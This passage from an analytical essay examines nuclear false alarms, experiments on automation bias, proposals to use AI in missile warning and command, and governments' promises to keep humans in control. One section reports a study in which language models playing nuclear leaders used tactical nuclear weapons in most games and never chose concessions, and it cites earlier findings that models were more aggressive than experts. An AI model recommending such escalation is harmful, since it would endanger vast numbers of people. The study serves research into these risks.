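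Crowe nevertheless recommended that Aegis show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays. Mistaken shootings still happen. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how, in December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18 from a nearby carrier.

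### The Minab school strike, 2026

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The evidence published so far does not show whether automation contributed to the deaths. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without AI, and showing that people relied too much on the software would require knowing what it recommended, what they saw and how long they had to check it.

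## What experiments show about people and automated advice

Experimenters can choose in advance when automated advice will be wrong and compare people who receive it with people who do not, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct what a crew saw and why they believed it. But experimenters have to use tasks that are much simpler and safer than judging a real missile warning.

### Simulated flights

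The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the computer's output as a shortcut instead of checking for themselves. With Mark Burdick, they tested the idea in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students completed simulated flights while watching a set of gauges and doing other tasks. Some also had a computerised aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid, though very reliable, could make mistakes.

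The experimenters made the aid fail in two ways. Sometimes it gave no prompt for an event that the gauges clearly showed, and students with the aid missed more of these events than students who had only the gauges. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error. At other times the aid prompted an action that the gauges contradicted, and many students took it anyway, which is a commission error. The omission result is better evidence that the aid itself caused mistakes, because students without the aid faced the same events. The commission errors allow no such comparison, because students without the aid received no prompts.

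In every nuclear false alarm, officers could have made a commission error by acting on an attack that was not happening. They could make an omission error only if the computers failed to flag a real launch, so the false alarms are almost no guide to how well officers would notice such a launch.

In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. They attributed it to limited attention, because someone with several tasks will look less often at the one a machine seems to be handling. A second person helps little if both rely on the same aid, or if each assumes that the other has checked.

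Some measures reduce the effect but cannot prevent it. In a simulated process-control task, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to rare failures of a decision aid, and these trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not seen it fail. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Making one person accountable may therefore help more than adding a second.

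### Nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it less. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. Each participant did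 five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds of the experiment.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI into a single index. They estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

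The top end of this curve is based on data from few people. Three-quarters of the index scores were below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The differences are also small compared with the combined effect of everything else that influenced whether people changed their answers.

A more basic problem is that changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a supposedly extensively tested system. A more useful measure is how often the changes were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This is more direct evidence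 than the curve that knowledge of AI helps people use it selectively.

Skill at the task mattered too. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers changed their answer more often when the AI was well tested (about 20% of the time) than when it was untested (16%). People followed a well-trained human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed an untested AI more often than a human still in training.

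### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. To identify clear mistakes, they looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against a visual guide.

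| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the AI was right and people did not switch | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

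Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. The row is probably a poor measure of this. Each cadet had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so the whole group would have had about 524 rounds with advice. That is so close to the reported 516 that the analysis must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If half of the advice was right, the cadets kept their answer in nearly 90% of those rounds, presumably in most cases because it was already correct. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

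Kahn and colleagues' historical example of aversion to automation is also doubtful. They write that the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, but Aegis did not identify aircraft types.

The same way of counting probably understates the difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public, because wrong advice can only mislead people who begin with the right answer, and the cadets seem to have done so more often. The cadets also responded to evidence about the adviser's reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

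It is less clear that military training explains the difference, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it does. The cadets were all from one country and took part in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used an AI chatbot. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, in return for a little course credit. The public's practice scores were barely better than chance, which suggests that many had not understood the task or were not trying. Someone who answers at random will often switch to a wrong answer without trusting the machine. The statistical adjustment corrects for part of this problem but not for the differences in country and year.

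The study offers only limited evidence about how a duty officer on a night shift would act. It suggests that young people in military training do not automatically defer to a computer, at least when they can check its advice in seconds. The officers who doubted NORAD's displays in 1979 and 1980 could check them against data straight from the sensors, much as the cadets could check the computer's advice against a visual guide. Petrov had only a doubtful picture from the same satellites that had raised the alarm.

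The conditions were otherwise very different. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and a mistake had no consequences for them. They had no superiors waiting for an answer and no checklist to follow. They also had not worked with the adviser for long, whereas an officer may have worked with a warning system for years and have strong expectations about when to believe it.

### Deciding whether to launch

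Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, designed The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts participants in the president's place. The name is the nickname for the card a president uses to authorise a launch. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* describes a scenario in which sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. Officers believe with high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, probably for its ICBM silos. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the launch plans has been trained to say nothing. The participant has to decide how to respond before the missiles destroy the silos.

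Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Riles, introducing a podcast interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, writes that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of a possible false alarm. In the December 2021 press report that ISPR reproduces, Kütt said that very few people had chosen not to respond, which suggests a higher share. According to a seminar notice from the Princeton program, the research consisted of one experiment and two sets of observations, so the two accounts may refer to different groups. Neither account gives the number of participants. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive, but asked it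 not to release them until December 2025.

The share who launch probably depends heavily on the choices presented. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write that many people choose not to launch when the options include "no launch", but most choose some form of retaliation when that option is missing. They give no figures but list an unpublished paper on the subject by Weiner, Kütt, Slovic and others. If they are right, the two-thirds figure partly reflects how the simulation presented the president's options. The result is still relevant, because a real president would also have to choose from prepared options.

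The participants faced a machine's warning, a deadline and a threat to the country's missiles all at once, so the two-thirds figure does not isolate the effect of automation bias either. But if real presidents behaved similarly, it would be unwise to rely on them to stop a false alarm. The protection would have to come from the officers below them, who have always stopped the false alarms so far.

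A smaller experiment did isolate the effect of automated advice on a launch decision. In it, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators and had under two minutes to decide whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

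| Experience with the AI | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI had raised one obvious false alarm in the first four crises | 9.1% |

These percentages come from groups of only about 35 to 45 people, and about two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have deferred just as readily to any expert source that had been right before. Even so, the effect is large and appeared after only four good experiences with the AI.

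People do not always defer in this way. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop at which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-generated information. The participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. The discussion often followed whoever spoke most confidently. The workshop had no comparison group and its summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion within an hour. It also suggests that an AI might have had little effect on Petrov's judgement, whether or not it agreed with his doubts.

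*Wargames as Data* (2023) discusses the International Crisis War Game, a three-hour simulation in which people with nuclear and cyber expertise act as a national security cabinet. The organisers vary the scenario to see how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect decisions about nuclear weapons. The game's realism is limited because only one side has human players, so no opponent reacts to what they do, and bad decisions have much weaker consequences than in a real crisis. Some players responded to a cyber threat in ways that were themselves dangerous, such as handing launch authority to lower commanders or relying on automation to launch.

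### Crying wolf

The experiment with the unreliable AI suggests letting operators see the system fail during training, but it could not show whether people who had learned to ignore the AI would also have ignored a true warning. The final warning was false, so ignoring it was the correct response.

After repeated false alarms, people respond less to the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it by warning volunteers of an electric shock and then cancelling the shock. They showed less fear the next time they heard the warning. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had people respond to alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. Most people's response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. For example, they responded about a quarter of the time to an alarm that was right a quarter of the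 time.

This strategy would be disastrous for missile warning. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a single alarm on an ordinary day has a 0.2% chance of being real. An officer who took 0.2% of alarms seriously, chosen at random, would take a real attack seriously about once in 500 times. An officer can reasonably think that any one alarm is probably false, but can't reasonably skip the telephone call that would settle the matter, because the cry-wolf effect does most harm when it stops people from checking.

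The cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined recorded alerts from American air traffic control and found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts were worse at responding to true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens and often act before the alert sounds, so they do not have to decide whether to trust it. SAC did not show the effect in June 1980 either, but only because its standing orders sent the bomber crews out for the second false alarm as they had for the first, even though its officers had good reason to doubt it.

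### When the machine is nearly always right

Lyell and Coiera (2016), in a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Finding mistakes gives people a reason to keep checking. If the advice is wrong one time in a thousand rather than one time in twenty, someone may check it for weeks without finding a mistake, and eventually they check less carefully or stop.

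Better automation can reduce the total number of mistakes even when operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong 1 time in 20 and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so that 1 piece of advice in 100 leads to a mistake. If another system is wrong 1 time in 1,000 and its operators catch only 20% of the errors, 1 piece of advice in 1,250 leads to a mistake. These invented figures show why an organisation might reasonably prefer the second system. That preference is harder to defend when a single mistake could start a nuclear war and the operators are there specifically to catch it.

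Experience with a missile-warning system can lead the same officer to doubt its alarms and trust a blank screen. Every serious alarm has been false, and because nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack, the system has always been right when it showed none. Such an officer might handle a false alarm very well yet be slow to notice a real launch that the computer had missed.

### Untested conditions

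None of these experiments tested serving warning officers at their own consoles or measured how people judge a warning at the end of a long night shift. None recreated the cross-checking between command posts that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that teams are also prone to automation bias may not apply when each member has a separate source of information.

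The evidence on training is also limited. Seeing a system fail can make people more careful soon afterwards, but the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts through months of trouble-free operation. They also do not show how many true warnings people would reject because of this added caution. Measuring that would require giving trained people both true and false warnings, in proportions closer to those they would meet at work.

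Advice that is almost never wrong is very hard to reproduce in an experiment. Horowitz and Kahn's participants completed about 90,000 rounds in total, and the advice was wrong in about half of the rounds that included it. If it had been wrong only once in every thousand rounds, the survey would have contained about 90 errors, and 99 participants in 100 would never have seen one. The few who did would have had at most nine earlier rounds to learn to trust the adviser. Researchers who wanted to find out how people handle the first error after a thousand correct answers would have to keep each participant at the task for a thousand rounds, and would get one useful observation from each.

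## AI in nuclear warning and the promises of human control

Long before modern AI, governments had to decide how much of a nuclear response to leave to machines. The best-known precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system that went on duty in 1985 and is often called the "Dead Hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders and cut their communications with the missile forces.

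### Perimeter

The journalist David Hoffman describes the system in *The Dead Hand*, drawing on Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. In a crisis, the leaders could give a duty crew in a deep bunker advance permission to act. If sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the crew lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff, the crew could launch command rockets. These would fly over the country, broadcasting a launch order to the surviving missiles.

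By Yarynich's account, Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter with no crew, but the leadership rejected it. Some former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War contradicted this and recalled an automatic trigger, though Yarynich's account is more detailed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published how it works now or what its crew is allowed to decide.

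Even if Perimeter's crew existed, it was a weak safeguard. It would have been underground, cut off from everyone who knew more, with a short list of conditions to check and no obvious reason to refuse once they were met. Unlike Petrov, who could telephone headquarters, the crew would have acted only when nobody was left to call.

Perimeter nevertheless offered better protection against false alarms than launch on warning does, because it waited for actual explosions. Leaders who are confident they can retaliate also have less reason to launch early. The system automated part of the retaliation and left people to judge whether an attack was coming. Current proposals for AI mostly concern that judgement.

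### What is in use and what is planned

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies three areas of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where AI could be used: strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Like much of the literature, it discusses "existing and potential use" together, which makes it hard to tell working systems from proposals.

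The clearest official statement of a plan comes from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the statement at length. The statement is good evidence that the command intended to use AI, but it also suggests that the command had not yet adopted much of it.

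Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, seems to disagree about the intention. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there is "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The article quotes Cotton's testimony but leaves out the sentence about the nuclear systems architecture. The omitted sentence is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim. The claim is easier to defend if it means only that nobody had publicly shown AI to be running inside NC3 by September 2025, though we could infer little from that about secret programmes.

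The use of AI is much better documented in the systems around NC3. Shanahan's examples include Project Maven, which analyses surveillance images, and the language models that US agencies are trying out for office and analytical work. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks feed into them or could. An intelligence summary written with a language model might therefore influence a nuclear decision even if the warning system itself uses no AI, and the decision-makers might not know that a model was involved. Shanahan considers this indirect influence "all but certain", and recommends that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

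Hays notes that many American NC3 components used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. Digital equipment makes it easier to expand the use of AI, and also opens new routes for a cyberattack.

### The case for AI

The strongest argument for using AI is that it could improve discrimination, which means telling a missile launch from something that resembles one. Warning satellites have recorded decades of missile tests and space launches, along with vast numbers of fires, reflections and other natural heat sources. A model trained on those recordings could learn how a plume brightens, moves and changes colour over time, instead of relying on a few handwritten rules. Such a model might have recognised the sunlight that caused the false alarm of September 1983.

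A second benefit is combining information that different people hold. Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch reached Moscow weeks in advance but apparently never reached the radar crew. Software that compared every new radar track with launch notices, satellite orbits and solar activity could have shown the crew the notice within seconds. A simple database could do most of this, but AI could help match a vaguely worded letter with an unexpected track.

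Supporters also hope AI will give people more time. According to Su and colleagues, AI could process large volumes of live data much faster and so detect an attack or unusual activity earlier. But this would save little time during an attack, because computing and assessment took only about a minute in Marsh's timetable. Most of the delay came from waiting for the radar, and software cannot shorten that wait. A government could gain several minutes only by relying on the satellite alone, and it would then lose the protection of a second sensor.

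AI could save more time by detecting unusual movements of missiles or submarines days before a launch, or by shortening the briefing a president needs after the assessment. But these uses involve intentions and choices, and the available data on those is much poorer.

Getting better at telling attacks from false alarms would not make an alarm believable on its own, either. Suppose that AI cut serious false alarms from two a year to one every ten years without missing more attacks. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a single alarm on an ordinary day would be real about 3.5% of the time, up from 0.2%. That would be a large improvement, with far fewer occasions for a mistake. But more than 96 alarms in 100 would still be false, and most officers would see at most one alarm in their careers.

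### The case against

Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so no model can learn from one. Su and colleagues describe a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI effectively. This is a strong objection to a model that has to determine whether a rocket is part of an attack, but a weak one to a model that only has to recognise the rocket, because rockets are plentiful. In 1995 the Russian radar correctly identified a large rocket, and the difficulty was knowing its purpose.

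Developers could fill the gap in training data with simulated attacks, but a model would then learn what planners imagine an attack looks like. The test scenario that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was such a simulation. A model trained on similar scenarios might have rated it a near-certain attack, because it would have matched the training examples more closely than a real attack could.

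Unfamiliar inputs cause a related problem. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the categories in its training data, so it can confidently assign a new kind of object to one of them. Many false alarms involved something new to the system, such as the Moon at Thule or the largest rocket ever launched from Andøya. Engineers can add a test for inputs unlike the training data, but the test will sometimes fail, and it could also flag a real attack by an unusual missile.

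Warning systems can also miss a real attack. Su and colleagues write that fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike may push states to adopt more AI. A government with that fear has a reason to set a low threshold for an alarm and accept more false ones.

It can also be hard to find out why a model reached its result. The SIPRI report cites Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in technology and security, who warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could leave people doubting its decisions in an emergency. Doubt can be useful, and it kept the earlier false alarms from escalating. But an officer who cannot find the grounds for a warning cannot check whether the doubt is justified, and may instead act out of habit, deference to rank or time pressure.

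Finally, several command posts may rely on the same model. Shanahan worries that a small error in one component could spread through connected systems and have much larger effects. Corrupted training data could do the same, as could an enemy who had learned which inputs mislead the model. Copies of the model at four posts would all make the same mistake if given the same data, a common-cause failure.

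### One number on the screen

Many of these concerns meet in a tempting design, a display that combines all the evidence into a single "probability of attack". It could remove the cues that officers used in 1980 and 1983 in four steps:

1. The software turns each sensor's data into a score. A satellite that has looked and found nothing should count heavily against an attack, while a radar that cannot yet see the missile should count for nothing. Once both are scores, an officer cannot tell which is which.
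2. The software combines the scores. If it treats two reports as independent when both passed through the same component, it counts one piece of evidence twice.
3. It adjusts the result for the political situation. Officers who know there is a crisis may then adjust it again in their heads.
4. It sends the result to every post, where identical numbers look like agreement.

Similar probabilities can also require different actions. Using the earlier figures, one unconfirmed alarm in a crisis gives a 15% probability of attack. Two matching sensors on a quiet day give about 14% if 1 in 100 false alarms comes from a component the sensors share. Officers should wait for the second sensor in the crisis, but check the shared component on the quiet day. A display that shows only the probability does not indicate which action is needed.

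Reporting the threat as a percentage would also have made the faulty chip of June 1980 more dangerous. The chip turned some zeros into twos, which produced absurd reports such as 2,020 missiles. With a percentage, a correct 0% could have become 2%, 20% or 22%, all of which are believable.

Petrov's computer already had a crude version of this display, which rated the reliability of the 1983 warning as "highest". Petrov could question the rating because he also had a missile count and a picture from the satellite, and knew something about the checks behind the rating. A better display would keep that kind of information visible.

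| Cue that helped officers | What a single probability does to it | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensors had detected nothing (1980) | Lowers the number without showing why | Whether each sensor has a detection, has none, or cannot see the missile yet |
| Missile counts made no sense (1980) | Hides the counts | Counts, launch points and predicted impacts |
| Command posts had different numbers (1980) | Gives every post the same result | The route each report took, with shared components marked |
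| Only five missiles appeared (1983) | Buries an assumption about how wars start | The count, separate from any estimate of intent |
| The satellite system was new and unreliable (1983) | May treat its reports as sound | Its past errors in similar conditions |

The sensor data on such a display would have to bypass the model. Otherwise a fault in the model could corrupt both the estimate and the evidence that officers use to check it. More detail also takes longer to read, and the crew of the Vincennes had accurate altitude figures but failed to use them.

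Showing officers the probability that an alarm is real may still be worthwhile. People are poor at taking base rates into account, and a well-calibrated model's estimate might help a frightened officer recognize that a lone alarm on a quiet day is almost certainly false. But someone has to choose the base rate used in the calculation, and officers should be able to see what it is.

### Language models in simulated crises

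A different use of AI is to advise leaders on what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how language models behave in nuclear crises by having them play the leaders. He pitted OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

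The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of them in words, without the scores Payne used to rank them.

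The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these accidents as GPT-5.2's choice, which shows how easily an accident can be mistaken for a decision. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

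GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories. The samples are also small. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its match against itself, so Gemini's 7% rate of strategic war is one game.

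These results provide very little evidence about whether AI could recognise a false alarm, because the models were choosing strategies to win a contest, not examining sensor data or deciding whether a reported launch was real. Human players did not face the same scenarios, so the study cannot show that the models were more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

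The study is more relevant to decision support. A model that gives restrained advice in an open-ended exercise may give very different advice when told that time is running out, as it would be under launch on warning. Anyone who wanted to use a model for decision support would need to test it under deadlines, with false warnings as well as real ones.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their wording differs in ways that matter for warning. Since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, US policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Cotton repeated this wording in 2025. The word "informing" extends the promise to the information a president receives.

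It is unclear how much of the warning process the policy requires people to carry out. Since the 1970s, computers have interpreted satellite signals before any officer sees them, so the policy cannot mean that a person carries out every step. It probably means that a person, such as NORAD's commander, must assess a warning before it reaches the president. That assessment would satisfy the policy's wording even if the person had only the model's result to examine.

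Congress added a policy statement in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. According to Hays, it says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Its examples, which do not include false warnings, are the working of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

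The United States, Britain and France promised in a 2022 UN working paper to maintain human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan also notes that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained a similar promise, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

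In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for human control and involvement in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that the blueprint was not legally binding and that China did not sign it.

China did agree to a narrower statement two months later. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording printed by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The official Chinese summary included the same point. This was an advance because the two governments had publicly agreed on a principle. But the statement covers only the decision, so a leader who approved a launch because an AI had reported an attack would still have kept human control in this sense.

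Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI, and called the principle "a good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

The UN General Assembly has passed broader resolutions, one in December 2024 on AI in the military domain and another in late 2025 on the possible risks of integrating AI into NC3. The United States and Russia voted against the second. Neither resolution binds the states that would have to change their systems.

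The newest promise is also the least precise. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two phrases set different limits, since the first covers every military decision and the second only major actions. "Involved" could also mean anything from weighing the evidence to pressing a button.

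No written text settles these questions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that the governments released no joint statement on AI. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", and Chinese state media quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

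Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a written declaration in Shenzhen. In the text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, but the dialogue could still cover AI in warning systems. So could the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

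| Promise | Mentions nuclear weapons | Mentions AI | Covers the information behind a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy as restated in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Only in a separate sentence on military AI | No |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as reported | No | Yes | Unclear |

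Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but no shared definition of control. Some governments may mean a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, and others a human "on the loop", who can only stop a system that otherwise acts by itself, as in Patriot's automatic mode. Even if governments agreed on a definition, compliance would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell how carefully an officer examined a recommendation before approving it.

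### Russia's "reliable data"

A promise of human control protects less when the human has only minutes to decide, so launch doctrine matters as much as the rules on AI. Russia's 2020 doctrine already allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile attack, before any warhead had exploded.

Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 kept that condition and widened another, so Russia may now also consider nuclear use if it receives reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have been launched on a massive scale and are crossing its border. The 2020 version had no such condition for aircraft and drones.

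Neither version specifies what makes data reliable, how many sensors must agree, or whether a person must make that judgement. The 2024 addition also makes warning harder, because drones and cruise missiles can turn, fly low and arrive in large mixed groups, whereas a ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path. A military might want AI to sort hundreds of them quickly, but their tracks would not show whether any carried a nuclear warhead.

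The border condition gives officers some time and a chance to collect more evidence. It also does not oblige anyone to respond. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night, and Russia has not answered with nuclear weapons.

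## What the cases share, and what a record without a disaster can prove

None of the nuclear false alarms ended in a launch. Officials have taken this as proof that human judgement works. Their critics attribute it to luck, or to command systems that would have stopped a mistake later. Comparing the cases helps to judge these explanations, but the cases are few and the evidence has many gaps.

### The cases side by side

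The table's plausibility and tension ratings are rough judgements. The last column gives the most serious step each country's procedures allowed on warning alone. For the 1960s, this is what SAC could do itself on an ambiguous warning. For 1983 and 1995, it follows Podvig's account of the Soviet and Russian system.

| Alarm | Source of error | Independent check | Plausibility | Tension | Time to resolve | Reversible steps | Next step allowed |
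|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Echoes from the Moon | No second type of sensor | Low | Moderate | Unknown | None in the official histories | Bomber launch, with recall |
| SAC blackout, 1961 | One failed switch | Radio from a bomber near Thule | High | High | Unknown | Bomber engines started | Bomber launch, with recall |
| Moorestown, 1962 | Test tape and a satellite | Other radars out of action | Fairly high | Extreme | Minutes | None ordered | Bomber launch, with recall |
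| Solar storm, 1967 | Radio noise from the Sun | Solar observatories | Fairly high | Fairly high | Unknown | Bombers positioned for take-off | Bomber launch, with recall |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Probably a falling rocket body | Other coastal radars | Low | Moderate | Minutes | None reported | Missile launch, if the president ordered it |
| Test data, November 1979 | Simulated attack | Direct sensor lines | Very high | Moderate | Under 6 minutes | Fighters and the president's aircraft took off | Missile launch, if the president ordered it |
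| Kuril launches, March 1980 | Odd impact forecast for a real missile | Unknown | Moderate | High | 5 minutes | SAC readiness changed, command aircraft began to roll | Missile launch, if the president ordered it |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | Corrupted messages | Direct sensor lines | Low | High | 2 to 3 minutes to disbelieve, 33 to end | Bomber engines started, one command aircraft took off | Missile launch, if the president ordered it |
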